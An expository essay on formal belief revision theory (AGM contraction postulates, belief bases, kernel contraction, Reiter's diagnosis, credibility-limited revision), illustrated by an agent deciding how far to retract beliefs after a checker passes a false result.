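# How far a detected error should propagate through an agent's beliefs

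## The question, the basic terms and a working example

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. The agent can be a person, a reasoning program or a database. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) divides the task into deciding which old beliefs to abandon, which new ones to accept, and how to keep the result consistent. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to abandon, because the agent has usually derived a belief from others, derived others from it, or taken it from a source that supplied other beliefs too. So an agent that finds an error has to decide how far the correction should go.

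Suppose an agent accepted a result because a checking process passed it, and now learns that the result is false. The smallest correction is to give up only that result. A wider correction is to give up whatever the agent derived from it as well. In the widest correction, the agent also stops trusting the checking process and gives up everything it accepted because that process passed it.

An agent that stops revising its beliefs too early may keep believing conclusions it drew from the false result, although it no longer has any reason for them. If the checking process was faulty, the agent may also hold other false results that the same fault let through, and it will keep accepting new ones. These errors are hard to notice afterwards because, once the agent has removed the one bad result, its remaining beliefs are consistent again and nothing prompts it to look further.

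An agent can also correct too much. If the fault was a single slip, an agent that discards everything the process ever passed loses true results, and has to establish them again or do without them. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) makes avoiding such losses the guiding consideration of the whole theory. He argues that information usually takes effort to acquire, so an agent should not lose it unnecessarily. Taken by itself, that advice favours small corrections, and much of the later dispute is about when a correction is too small.

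### Beliefs as sentences

Gärdenfors introduces the problem with a database that holds four sentences: all European swans are white, the bird caught in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one sentence must be removed. Removing any one is enough to block the false conclusion, and logic does not determine which one to remove.

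The theory needs a notation for "together they imply". For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of all the logical consequences of A. If A is the set of four swan sentences, then "the bird in the trap is white" belongs to Cn(A). The operation obeys three rules:

- Every sentence in a set is among the set's consequences: A ⊆ Cn(A).
- A larger set has at least the consequences of a smaller one: if A ⊆ A′, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(A′). Logicians call this monotony.
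- Taking consequences a second time yields nothing new: Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A).

Monotony means that adding a sentence never removes a consequence. If the agent adds "the bird is not white" to its database, "the bird is white" still follows from the other four sentences, so the agent has to remove at least one of them to correct the error.

A belief set, written K, is a set of sentences that contains all its consequences, so that K = Cn(K). The belief set of the swan database includes the four sentences, the conclusion that the bird is white, and infinitely many trivial consequences, such as "the bird is white or the moon is made of cheese". No real agent has all of these in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi answered this worry by treating a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or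 not she actually believes it.

A belief base, written B, is a set of sentences that the agent holds in their own right and from which it derives its other beliefs. It is not closed under consequence. The four swan sentences form a belief base, and "the bird is white" is a merely derived belief outside it. If a merely derived belief loses its support in the base, the agent gives it up without a separate decision.

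Two agents can have the same belief set but different bases, and the same correction can then affect them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two observers of politics, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe holds p and q as two separate beliefs. Bob holds p together with the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it (p↔q), so his belief set is identical to Abe's. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it. To determine how far a correction should propagate, one therefore needs to know which beliefs the agent holds independently and which it merely derived, as well as what it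 believes.

### The three operations

The standard theory works with three kinds of change.

| Operation | Notation | Effect | With the swans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | K÷p | The agent gives up p and adds nothing. | The agent hears that the light at the trap was poor, and stops believing that the bird is white. |
| Expansion | K+p | The agent adds p and its consequences and removes nothing. | The agent learns that the bird is young. |
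| Revision | K*p | The agent accepts p and removes whatever must go for the result to be consistent. | The agent sees that the bird is black. |

Expansion is the simplest operation because its exact definition, K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), leaves the agent no choices. But it is useless when the new sentence contradicts the old ones, since every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic. An agent that expanded its swan beliefs with "the bird is not white" would be committed to every sentence, including "Sweden is in Asia".

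No such formula exists for contraction or revision. To contract by "the bird is white", the agent must also give up at least one of the four sentences that together imply it, and must choose which. Revision involves the same choice, and can be built from the other two operations by first contracting by the negation of the new sentence and then adding the new sentence.

Gärdenfors points out that even after the agent has decided which belief to blame, it still has to decide how much of that belief to keep. Suppose it blames the general claim that all European swans are white. It could still keep a weaker claim that follows from this one, such as that every European swan except the one in the trap is white, or that every European swan is white apart from some of the Swedish ones.

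### Where the theory came from

Belief revision became a distinct subject in the mid-1980s, when two lines of work met. One came from computer science, where programmers needed ways to update a database without leaving contradictions in it. Jon Doyle built truth maintenance systems (1979), programs that record which beliefs support which. The other came from philosophy. In the 1970s Levi posed many of the problems the field still works on and supplied much of its formal framework. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, where a rule that a legislator wants to remove may still follow from other rules, and Peter Gärdenfors had been working on conditional sentences. Their joint paper, *On the logic of theory change* (1985), combined the general postulates that Gärdenfors had proposed with the explicit constructions that Alchourrón and Makinson had studied.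 The resulting theory is called AGM, after their initials.

The two lines differed over whether it matters where a belief came from. In a passage that Tamminga quotes, Levi wrote in 1980 that "Epistemologists ought to care for the improvement of knowledge rather than its pedigree." Doyle's systems, by contrast, record where each belief came from. Gärdenfors calls the corresponding philosophical positions the foundations theory and the coherence theory. In the foundations theory, an agent keeps track of its justifications and begins a change of belief by giving up every belief that no longer has a satisfactory one. In the coherence theory, the agent looks only at how its present beliefs fit together and makes the smallest change that leaves them consistent and sufficiently coherent.

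The disagreement affects how far a correction should spread. Suppose a mathematician learns that a lemma is false, and her only argument for a theorem depends on it. If the foundations theory is right, she should withdraw the theorem too. Under the coherence theory, she need not withdraw it as long as it contradicts nothing else she believes. Gärdenfors had argued for the coherence theory. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had exaggerated the difference between the two theories, and that keeping records of reasons is the most direct way to compute what the coherence theory requires.

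Belief bases resemble the foundations theory in treating some beliefs as more basic than others. Writers in the field have often gone further and matched belief bases with the foundations theory and belief sets with the coherence theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this match, with good reason. Coherence theorists hold that beliefs support one another, but belief sets also include mere logical consequences, such as the belief that France has its capital in Paris or in Rome. That belief rests entirely on the one about Paris and supports no other belief.

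### The checker that passed a false result

An agent has three results, a, b and c, and runs each of them through a checker. The checker could be a proof verifier, a suite of software tests or a colleague who reads drafts. Whatever it is, it serves as an evaluator, meaning a process whose verdicts the agent uses to decide what to accept. All three results pass, and the agent has no other evidence for any of them. The agent also holds an unrelated belief, d, for instance that the library closes at six. Its belief base is

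B = {s, s→a, s→b, s→c, d}

where s says that the checker is sound and the arrow is the "if … then" of classical logic. The agent believes s→a (if the checker is sound, then a holds) because the checker passed a, and it believes s→b and s→c on the same grounds. None of the three results is itself a member of the base. The agent derives each one from s and the matching conditional, so Cn(B) contains a, b and c as well as s and d.

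The agent then learns from a counterexample that a is false (¬a). Since s and s→a together imply a, the agent cannot keep both alongside ¬a. The other three sentences are not involved in the contradiction. Two obvious repairs each remove one sentence before adding ¬a.

| | Drop s→a | Drop s |
|---|---|---|
| Base afterwards | {s, s→b, s→c, d, ¬a} | {s→a, s→b, s→c, d, ¬a} |
| Results the agent loses | a | a, b and c |
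| Results the agent keeps | b and c | none |
| The unrelated belief d | kept | kept |
| The checker | still sound | not sound |

If the agent drops s→a, it still has s, s→b and s→c, so it can still derive b and c, and the only result it loses is a. If it drops s, all three conditionals lose the premise they need, and it can no longer derive a, b or c. It then suspends judgement on b and c rather than believing them false, because a result that an unsound checker passed may still be true. Dropping s at first means only that the agent stops trusting the checker, but s→a and ¬a together imply ¬s, so it ends up believing that the checker is unsound.

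Both repairs delete one of the five sentences, but one repair loses one result and the other loses three. An instruction to change as little as possible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what to count, such as deleted sentences or lost results. Gärdenfors concedes that it is hard to give a precise measure of lost information.

What each repair means in practice depends on what "sound" means. If it means that the checker never passes anything false, an agent that keeps s and accepts ¬a must conclude that the checker did not really pass a. Perhaps the agent misread the output or ran the check on an earlier version. If it can confirm that the checker passed this very result, s→a is beyond doubt and the agent must drop s. If "sound" means only "reliable enough to act on", the agent can instead drop s→a, treating a as an exception while otherwise still trusting the checker. This second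 reading is more lenient but also riskier, since whatever made the checker pass a may have made it pass b as well.

Nothing in B rests on a, so the example does not yet cover conclusions drawn from the false result. If the base also contained a→e, the agent would have believed e, and it would lose e under either repair unless it had other support for it. The agent keeps d under both repairs, and would lose it only if it reacted to the contradiction by emptying the whole base.

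The problem would have been much easier if the agent had reached its beliefs differently. Suppose a second agent has the base {s, a, b, c, d} because it worked through each result for itself and also happens to think that the checker is sound. As with Abe and Bob, the two agents have the same belief set before the correction, because a implies s→a, while s and s→a imply a, and likewise for b and c. But when the second agent learns ¬a, it only has to remove a. It could later stop trusting the checker and still keep b and c.

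The first agent might want a repair between its two options, such as believing that the checker is sound on everything except results like a. With suitable conditionals, that belief would save b and c without calling the checker sound on everything. But it is not in B, and contracting a base only removes sentences. An agent that recorded its trust as the single sentence s can withdraw all of that trust or none of it. To withdraw part, it has to add a new, weaker belief, and it needs some evidence about where the checker goes wrong to decide what that belief should be.

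The five sentences also don't show whether s or s→a is to blame. The AGM theory makes the choice using entrenchment, an ordering of the agent's beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up, or some equivalent device. An agent that ranks s above s→a will lose one result, and an agent with the opposite ranking will lose three. According to Almeida and Casals, one of the theory's practical gaps is that it requires such preferences but offers little guidance on how to obtain them.

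## Finding which beliefs are in conflict

In the checker example, it was easy to see that s and s→a conflict with ¬a. An agent with thousands of beliefs has to search for such a conflict. Whether it can find one depends on how it stores its beliefs, and a logically closed belief set is useless for this search.

### Why a closed belief set hides the contradiction

Let K = Cn(B) be the belief set of the agent that relied on the checker, so that K contains a. If the agent adds ¬a and takes all the consequences, every sentence follows, as with the swans, which logicians call explosion. The agent can derive any sentence x in two steps. It derives "a or x" from a, and then derives x from "a or x" and ¬a.

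The agent with the swan database would arrive at the same set after adding that the bird is black, because classical logic has only one inconsistent belief set, the set of every sentence in the language. Once an agent reaches it, nothing in the set shows what the agent believed before or what the contradiction was about, and no rule for removing sentences can recover that information.

The standard theory avoids this problem by having the agent remove *a* before it adds ¬*a*. This works when a single new sentence introduces the contradiction, but it does not help an agent that discovers a contradiction among beliefs it already holds.

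A belief base does better. When the first agent adds ¬a to its base, it gets

B′ = {s, s→a, s→b, s→c, d, ¬a}.

The consequences of B′ explode too, but B′ itself is still a list of six particular sentences, and it differs from the inconsistent list that the swan agent holds. The agent can therefore go back to the list and repair it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced this operation in 1991 under the name of consolidation. To consolidate a base, the agent contracts it by ⊥, a symbol for an arbitrary contradiction:

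B′! = B′÷⊥

The agent removes sentences until the remaining ones no longer imply a contradiction, which is to say until they are consistent.

### Kernels and incisions

To know what to remove, the agent looks for the smallest parts of the base that are already inconsistent. Hansson's general notion is the kernel, and Wassermann (2000), in *Local Diagnosis*, states its definition in three conditions. A set X is a p-kernel of a base B if

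- X is a subset of B,
- X implies p, and
- no proper subset of X implies p.

A ⊥-kernel is therefore a minimal inconsistent set: it is inconsistent, but becomes consistent if any one of its members goes.

The base B′ has exactly one minimal inconsistent subset, {s, s→a, ¬a}. There is no other because removing any one of these three sentences from B′ leaves five that can all be true together.

| Sentence taken away | A situation in which the other five are true |
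|---|---|
| s | The checker is unsound, a is false, and d is true. |
| s→a | The checker is sound, a is false, and b, c and d are true. |
| ¬a | The checker is sound, and a, b, c and d are true. |

Removing any one of s, s→a and ¬a leaves the rest of B′ consistent. Every inconsistent subset of B′ therefore contains all three, so {s, s→a, ¬a} is the only minimal inconsistent subset.

Logically, the agent must give up at least one of s, s→a and ¬a, and removing s→b, s→c or d would not resolve the contradiction. The calculation doesn't determine which of the three to remove, because they all play the same part in the contradiction. It also doesn't show what the agent would lose by removing each one.

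Hansson represents the choice by an incision function, which selects at least one sentence from every kernel and selects nothing from outside the kernels. If σ is the incision function and B⊥⊥p is the collection of all p-kernels of B, then kernel contraction removes exactly what σ selects:

B÷p = B \ σ(B⊥⊥p)

An incision function may select more beliefs than it needs to. In the example, it could remove both s and s→a, leaving {s→b, s→c, d, ¬a}. The agent loses the same three results as when it removes s alone, but it no longer concludes that the checker is unsound, because that conclusion needed s→a. Deleting fewer beliefs can therefore leave the agent with a stronger conclusion, since deleting both leaves it with no view on whether the checker is sound.

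### Several conflicts at once

If there is only one kernel, the agent can remove any one of its sentences. If there are several, it must remove at least one sentence from each, though a single sentence can count for more than one kernel if they overlap. Engineers had met the same problem when tracing faults in machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave a general method for solving it that starts from a description of how a device should behave and an observation that it behaves otherwise.

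His main example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits and outputs a sum digit and a carry digit. It has five gates:

- X1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs differ.
- X2 outputs 1 if X1's output and the third input differ. This is the sum digit.
- A1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1.
- A2 outputs 1 if X1's output and the third input are both 1.
- O1 outputs 1 if A1 or A2 does. This is the carry digit.

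For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1. The circuit outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0, so both are wrong.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. If X1 and X2 both work, X1 outputs 1 and the sum digit is 0, but the observed sum digit is 1. So {X1, X2} is a conflict set. If X1, A2 and O1 all work, the carry digit is 1, but the observed carry digit is 0, so {X1, A2, O1} is another conflict set, which also contains X1.

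A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses, the minimal sets of components whose failure would explain the observation, are exactly the minimal hitting sets. A set is minimal here if none of its members is superfluous, even if another such set has fewer members.

His procedure finds these sets by building a tree. At each branching it calls a theorem prover, a program that looks for a contradiction and reports which components the contradiction involves. For the adder the search can go as follows:

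1. The program calls the prover on all five gates, and the prover returns {X1, X2}. At least one of these must be faulty, so the search splits in two.
2. On the branch where X1 is faulty, the program calls the prover on the other four gates. There is no conflict among them, so {X1} is a diagnosis.
3. On the branch where X2 is faulty, the prover returns the conflict {X1, A2, O1} from the other four gates. The search splits in three.
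4. With X2 and A2 faulty, no conflict remains, so {X2, A2} is a diagnosis.
5. With X2 and O1 faulty, no conflict remains either, so {X2, O1} is a diagnosis.

The last branch, with X2 and X1 both faulty, needs no call because {X1} alone is already a diagnosis. The program has found all three diagnoses with five calls, whereas testing every possible set of faulty gates would take 32.

Reiter also proved that if the components outside a diagnosis all work, then the ones inside it must be faulty. For example, if X2, A1, A2 and O1 work, then X1 does not. Similarly, an agent that removes no more than it has to comes to disbelieve what it removed, as happened with the checker.

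#### From circuits to beliefs

Wassermann shows that this procedure closely matches kernel contraction. The belief base consists of the device's description and the assumptions that each component works, and the observation is the new sentence. The assumptions inside an inconsistent kernel form a conflict set, and a minimal hitting set corresponds to a minimal incision. But an incision function can select any sentence in a kernel, while Reiter's procedure removes only assumptions that components work, never the description or the observation.

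That restriction would settle the checker case in advance. In Reiter's scheme, s is the assumption that a component works, and s→a is part of the description of what follows if it does. The only conflict set is {s}, so the only diagnosis is that the checker is unsound. To make the local repair possible, whoever sets up the problem has to add an assumption about the particular run, such as r, that the check of a used the right file, and replace s→a with (s∧r)→a. The conflict set is then {s, r}, and the agent can blame either the checker or the run. Automatic diagnosis can therefore find a local repair only if the setup includes a local assumption that the agent is allowed to reject.

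Now suppose the agent learns that b is also false. Its original base, with ¬a and ¬b added, has two kernels, {s, s→a, ¬a} and {s, s→b, ¬b}, which share s. If the agent trusts both reports, it has two minimal repairs. It can delete s, which blames the checker, or delete both s→a and s→b, which excuses it. Excusing the checker now takes one more deletion than blaming it, whereas after one false result each took a single deletion.

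Reiter remarks that people usually judge a single fault more likely than several, because they expect components to fail independently. That is a reason to blame the checker after a second false result. But if the two exceptions are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, both occur with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and an agent that considers an unsound checker even less likely than that should still prefer the two exceptions. Both repairs are minimal hitting sets, so the procedure returns both, and the agent has to compare their probabilities itself.

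Further evidence can also decide between diagnoses, and part of Reiter's theory covers how to choose measurements. In the adder, an engineer could measure the output of X1. If it is 0, X1 is faulty. If it is 1, X1 worked correctly on these inputs, so X2 and either A2 or O1 must be faulty.

#### What the search costs

This search requires testing whether a set of sentences is consistent, and no program can do that for every set in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", which is why Reiter puts the word "algorithm" in quotation marks. The test always finishes for digital circuits and for any base like B that uses only "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

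The search for repairs may still take very long. Even when all the conflicts are known, finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all cases. There can also be very many repairs. Twenty conflicts of two sentences each, that share no sentences, have 2²⁰ minimal hitting sets, which is more than a million. Reiter's tree produces smaller repairs before larger ones, so an agent that needs only repairs of one or two sentences can stop early. Wassermann reduces the work by first following the device's connections outwards from the observation, which leaves only three of the eleven components to examine in her example circuit.

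*A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) also repairs a mistake in Reiter's published procedure. The procedure closes a branch that duplicates another, and deletes a branch if the prover later returns a smaller conflict that makes it unnecessary. Sometimes it closes the duplicate and then deletes the original, losing a correct diagnosis. For the conflicts {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {2}, it can miss the minimal hitting set {1, 2}. The corrected version joins duplicate branches at a shared point, which is kept as long as at least one path leads to it. The problem arises only if the prover returns conflicts that are not minimal.

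The underlying theory is still used in *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), which characterises minimal diagnoses as the minimal hitting sets of all minimal conflicts.

### Rejecting the report

The third member of the kernel is the report ¬a. Reiter's procedure never removes it, and neither does standard revision, whose success postulate requires the agent to believe any sentence it revises by. But a counterexample can contain an error. If the agent has good reason to trust the checker and little reason to trust whoever produced the counterexample, it may do best to keep a. Several operations allow this, and they are called non-prioritised because they do not automatically rank new information above old.

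**Semi-revision** treats the new sentence like any other member of the base. The agent adds it and then consolidates:

B?p = (B ∪ {p})!

In the checker's case, the incision function is free to remove any of s, s→a and ¬a. If it removes ¬a, the agent is back at B and believes all three results again. The agent is meant to accept a report only if the report has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. The formula makes sense only for bases. With closed belief sets, any two agents that met a contradiction would pass through the same inconsistent set and end up with the same beliefs, however different their beliefs had been.

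**Screened revision**, which Makinson proposed in 1997, protects a chosen set of core beliefs. If the new sentence is consistent with the core beliefs that the agent actually holds, the agent revises by it without giving up any of them. Otherwise it ignores the sentence. What happens to the checker depends entirely on the core:

| Core beliefs | Response to ¬a | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s | accept | s→a goes, and the agent keeps b and c |
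| s→a | accept | s goes, and the agent loses b and c |
| s and s→a | reject | nothing changes, and the agent still believes a |

An agent with s in its core can accept any number of counterexamples without doubting the checker, because it treats each false result as an exception and deletes only the conditional linking s to that result. If its core also contains s→a, it cannot learn that a is false.

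**Credibility-limited revision** replaces the core with a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the agent revises by p in the standard way. Otherwise, it leaves its beliefs unchanged. If ¬a is not credible, the agent therefore keeps a. If ¬a is credible, the agent still has to choose between s and s→a. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes the underlying idea as a trade-off, in which an agent gives up the success postulate by ignoring a destabilising input so that its beliefs stay consistent.

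The trade works less well for an agent whose beliefs are already inconsistent. Sauerwald (2024) showed in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* that when inconsistent belief sets are allowed, none of the standard AGM revision operators counts as credibility-limited. He extended the definition to include them.

Refusing a report can also commit an agent to more than it intended. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) uses the condition that if a sentence is not credible, its negation must survive revision by every credible sentence. Suppose an agent treats ¬a, the report that one result is false, as not credible. Then a must survive any credible report. But the agent believes a only because it trusts the checker, and would lose a if it learned that the checker is unsound (¬s). To satisfy the condition, it must therefore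 treat ¬s as not credible too, and so refuse reports that the checker is unsound.

Garapa and colleagues also study an intermediate approach with two levels of credibility. The agent accepts a report at the higher level. A report at the lower level raises doubt but isn't credible enough to believe, so the agent gives up whatever contradicts it without adding the report to its beliefs. If ¬a is at the lower level, the agent stops believing a without coming to believe ¬a. It still has to drop s or s→a. But if it drops s, it doesn't conclude that the checker is unsound, because it would need ¬a to derive that. This approach suits a counterexample that nobody has verified yet.

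**Selective revision** lets the agent accept part of a report. A function f turns the new sentence p into a weaker sentence that follows from it, and the agent revises by the weaker one:

K∘p = K*f(p)

The function needs some further restriction, because "a or not a" also follows from every report, and an agent that accepted only that would learn nothing. In *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, Aravanis and Koutras (2026) consider requiring the agent to accept the most informative part of the input that is still credible. They study belief update, where the input describes a change in the world instead of correcting a mistake about it. In their example, someone instructs a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup may be broken. A broken cup can still be moved, so the robot should expect to carry out that half of the instruction. A rule that accepts or rejects the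 whole input doesn't let the robot accept only that half.

In the checker example, selective revision is useful when a report makes more than one claim. Suppose a colleague says that a is false and that the checker is unsound (¬a∧¬s), but gives a counterexample only for the first claim. The agent can set f(¬a∧¬s) = ¬a and revise by ¬a alone. But if it keeps s→a, it will derive ¬s from ¬a, and so accept the second claim anyway.

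## Removing a belief: the contraction postulates

Suppose nobody has yet verified the counterexample to a. The agent then has a reason to stop believing a, but not enough reason to believe ¬a. It needs a contraction, K÷a, where K = Cn(B) is its belief set. Many different sets lack a, including some absurd ones, so the AGM theory starts with the contraction postulates, which are conditions that any acceptable contraction must satisfy. Almeida and Casals explain that these postulates treat the operation as a black box, because they restrict its results but leave open how the agent computes them.

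### The six basic postulates

| Postulate | Formula | In words | Example of what it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The agent believes everything that follows from what it has left. | Keeping s and s→b but giving up b |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K÷p | The agent no longer believes p, unless p is a logical truth. | Holding on to a |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs. | Concluding that the checker is unsound |
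| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | If the agent did not believe p, nothing changes. | Dropping s in order to give up a result the agent never believed |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment. | Dropping s to give up a, but keeping s to give up "not not a" |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | If the agent adds p again, it gets all its old beliefs back. | Losing so much with a that adding a again does not restore d |

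Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths, such as "a or not a", which follow without any premises. The success postulate exempts them because every closed set contains them, so the agent cannot give them up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records doubts about Success, because an agent may refuse to give up some beliefs that are not logical truths. It even records doubts about Inclusion, because an agent that stops believing something has usually just learned something else, which arguably belongs in the result. The agent in the example now knows at least that someone claims to have a counterexample.

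Without Recovery, the other five postulates put no limit on how much the agent loses. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, shows this with an operation that satisfies all five:

- K÷p = K if p ∉ K
- K÷p = Cn(∅) if p ∈ K

An agent that gave up a in this way would forget everything except the logical truths, including when the library closes. Recovery rules out this operation, because adding a to Cn(∅) gives only the consequences of a, and d is not one of them. Makinson called any operation that satisfies the other five postulates a "withdrawal", whether or not it satisfies Recovery.

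Recovery is also the postulate that critics attack most, but it remains part of the standard definition. *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026), which studies contraction in a logic for describing events over time, calls a contraction "rational" only if it satisfies all six postulates.

### Giving up a conjunction

An agent can learn that a group of its beliefs contains an error without learning which belief is wrong. Suppose a colleague gives the agent reason to doubt that a and b are both true. The agent then has to contract by a∧b, which means giving up a, b or both. Two supplementary postulates relate this contraction to contracting by a alone and by b alone.

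- Conjunctive overlap: (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q). If a belief would survive giving up p and would also survive giving up q, it survives giving up p∧q. This forbids the agent to lose d here if it would have kept d in both of the simpler cases.
- Conjunctive inclusion: if p ∉ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p. If the agent responds by giving up p, it also gives up whatever it would have lost by giving up p alone. Suppose it would stop trusting the checker if it gave up a. The postulate then forbids it to give up a here and go on trusting the checker.

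Given the basic postulates, these two together are equivalent to the condition that K÷(p∧q) must be K÷p, K÷q or the intersection of the two. Fermé explains that an agent who values one of the two beliefs less gives up that one, while an agent who values them equally keeps only the beliefs that would remain whichever one it gave up.

### Building a contraction from remainders

The postulates do not tell the agent how to find a suitable result. Alchourrón and colleagues supplied a method, which has three steps.

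1. List the remainders. A remainder of K by p is a subset of K that does not imply p and that would imply p if the agent added any other member of K to it. K⊥p is the collection of all of them.
2. Select the best ones. A selection function γ picks at least one remainder from K⊥p. If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders, and the agent keeps K as it is.
3. Keep what the selected remainders have in common: K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p).

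They named the result partial meet contraction, because "meet" is another word for intersection and the agent intersects only some of the remainders.

The same method works for a belief base, and the checker's base is small enough to work through by hand. A subset of B = {s, s→a, s→b, s→c, d} implies a only if it contains both s and s→a. A remainder therefore leaves out one of these two sentences and keeps everything else. B⊥a has exactly two members, {s, s→b, s→c, d} and {s→a, s→b, s→c, d}, so the agent has three possible selections.

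| Selection | Base afterwards | Results the agent keeps | Does it trust the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only {s, s→b, s→c, d} | {s, s→b, s→c, d} | b and c | yes |
| Only {s→a, s→b, s→c, d} | {s→a, s→b, s→c, d} | none | no |
| Both | {s→b, s→c, d} | none | no |

The correction is local if the agent selects only the remainder that contains s, and deep if it selects only the one without s, because it then gives up the belief that all three results depend on.

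If the agent selects both remainders, it loses both s and s→a. Dropping either would have been enough, but dropping both can help later. Suppose an audit shows that the checker is sound, and the agent adds s again. It then gets back b and c but not a. If it had kept s→a, it would also derive a immediately, even though nobody has dealt with the doubt about a.

#### The representation theorems

The main result of the 1985 paper is that an operation on a belief set K is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Recovery. So every selection function produces an operation that satisfies all six postulates. Conversely, if an agent's contractions satisfy all six, some selection function yields the same results, even if the agent computes them in another way.

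A selection function can still prefer one remainder to another in one contraction and reverse that preference in the next. To prevent this, the agent can rank the remainders by a fixed relation and always select those that rank at least as high as every other available remainder. If the relation is also transitive, the resulting operation satisfies the two postulates for conjunctions. By a second theorem, the partial meet contractions obtained from a transitive relation are exactly the operations that satisfy all eight postulates.

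Belief bases need different postulates. Hansson proved that an operation on a base B is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies Success, Inclusion and two further conditions:

- Relevance: if q ∈ B and q ∉ B÷p, then there is a set B′ such that B÷p ⊆ B′ ⊆ B, p ∉ Cn(B′) and p ∈ Cn(B′ ∪ {q}).
- Uniformity: if every subset of B that implies p also implies q, and vice versa, then B÷p = B÷q.

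Relevance allows the agent to remove a sentence only if that sentence would complete a derivation of p from other members of the base. In the example, s and s→a pass this test, and s→b, s→c and d fail it. Relevance therefore allows all three selections in the table, and the agent keeps its belief about the library's closing time under each of them.

Uniformity is stronger than Extensionality. The sentences a and s∧a are not logically equivalent, but the agent can derive either of them only from s and s→a together. Uniformity therefore requires the same result whether the agent gives up a or s∧a. The list for bases omits Recovery because contraction on a base can violate it.

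### The two extremes

Maxichoice contraction, in which the agent always selects a single remainder, keeps far too much when applied to a belief set. The agent would always contract this way if minimal loss were all that mattered, since any larger result would imply p.

To see why, let r be the sentence "it will rain tomorrow", on which the agent has no opinion. Since K contains a, it also contains the consequences a∨r and a∨¬r. Together they imply a, so no remainder X of K by a contains both. Suppose X lacks a∨r. Because X is maximal, X and a∨r together imply a. So X implies (a∨r)→a, which is equivalent to a∨¬r. Every remainder therefore contains exactly one of a∨r and a∨¬r.

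Fermé gives the example of someone who believes that it is four o'clock and then finds that his watch has stopped. If he removes that belief by maxichoice contraction, he must keep either "it is four o'clock or there is life after death" or "it is four o'clock or there is no life after death", though he has no reason to keep either.

The effect is worse if the agent then accepts the negation of the belief it gave up. If it has kept a∨r and now learns ¬a, it concludes r, that it will rain tomorrow. Since r could have been any sentence, finding one false result leaves the agent with an opinion on every question its language can express.

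The other extreme is full meet contraction, in which the agent always intersects all the remainders. On a belief set this keeps far too little. If the agent believed p, what it has left is

K÷p = Cn({¬p}) ∩ K,

so it keeps an old belief only if that belief follows from ¬p. The library's closing time does not follow from ¬a, so the agent forgets it. It keeps only weaker sentences such as a→d. If it then accepts ¬a, it believes ¬a and its consequences and nothing else.

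Neither problem arises in the checker's base. The first two rows of the table are maxichoice contractions, and neither gives the agent an opinion about the weather, because a∨r and a∨¬r are not members of B. The third row is full meet contraction, and the agent still knows when the library closes. Maxichoice and full meet contraction give absurd results for belief sets because a belief set contains countless trivial consequences, and the method treats each of them as worth keeping.

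Maxichoice and full meet contraction both satisfy Recovery. Fermé asks how Recovery can guarantee minimal change if it allows results that are much too large and others that are much too small. A contraction satisfies Recovery if and only if it keeps at least as much as full meet contraction does. Full meet contraction also satisfies the postulates for conjunctions, so an agent can obey all eight postulates and still give up an unrelated belief, such as when the library closes, because one of the agent's results was doubtful.

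### What Recovery brings back

Some everyday cases fit Recovery well. Hansson describes someone who believes he has his latchkey on him, feels in the pocket where he usually keeps it, and does not find it. Half a second later he finds the key, and he seems to regain all his old beliefs.

Restating Recovery helps show where it goes wrong. Adding p to K÷p restores an old belief q if and only if K÷p contains p→q. So an agent that gives up p and satisfies Recovery must keep the conditional p→q for every q it used to believe.

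One well-known counterexample to Recovery concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter, and then discovers that the book is a novel. He gives up even the belief that she had a child. By Recovery, he must still believe that if she had a child, she had both a son and a daughter. When a reliable source later tells him that she did have a child, he again believes the novel's claim that she had a son and a daughter.

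In another case, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. She then receives information that makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she has to stop believing that he is a mass murderer too. But by Recovery she keeps the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". When she learns that he is a shoplifter, she infers that he is a criminal and therefore a mass murderer. She reaches this conclusion after learning of a much less serious crime, rather than relearning from the same source that he is a criminal.

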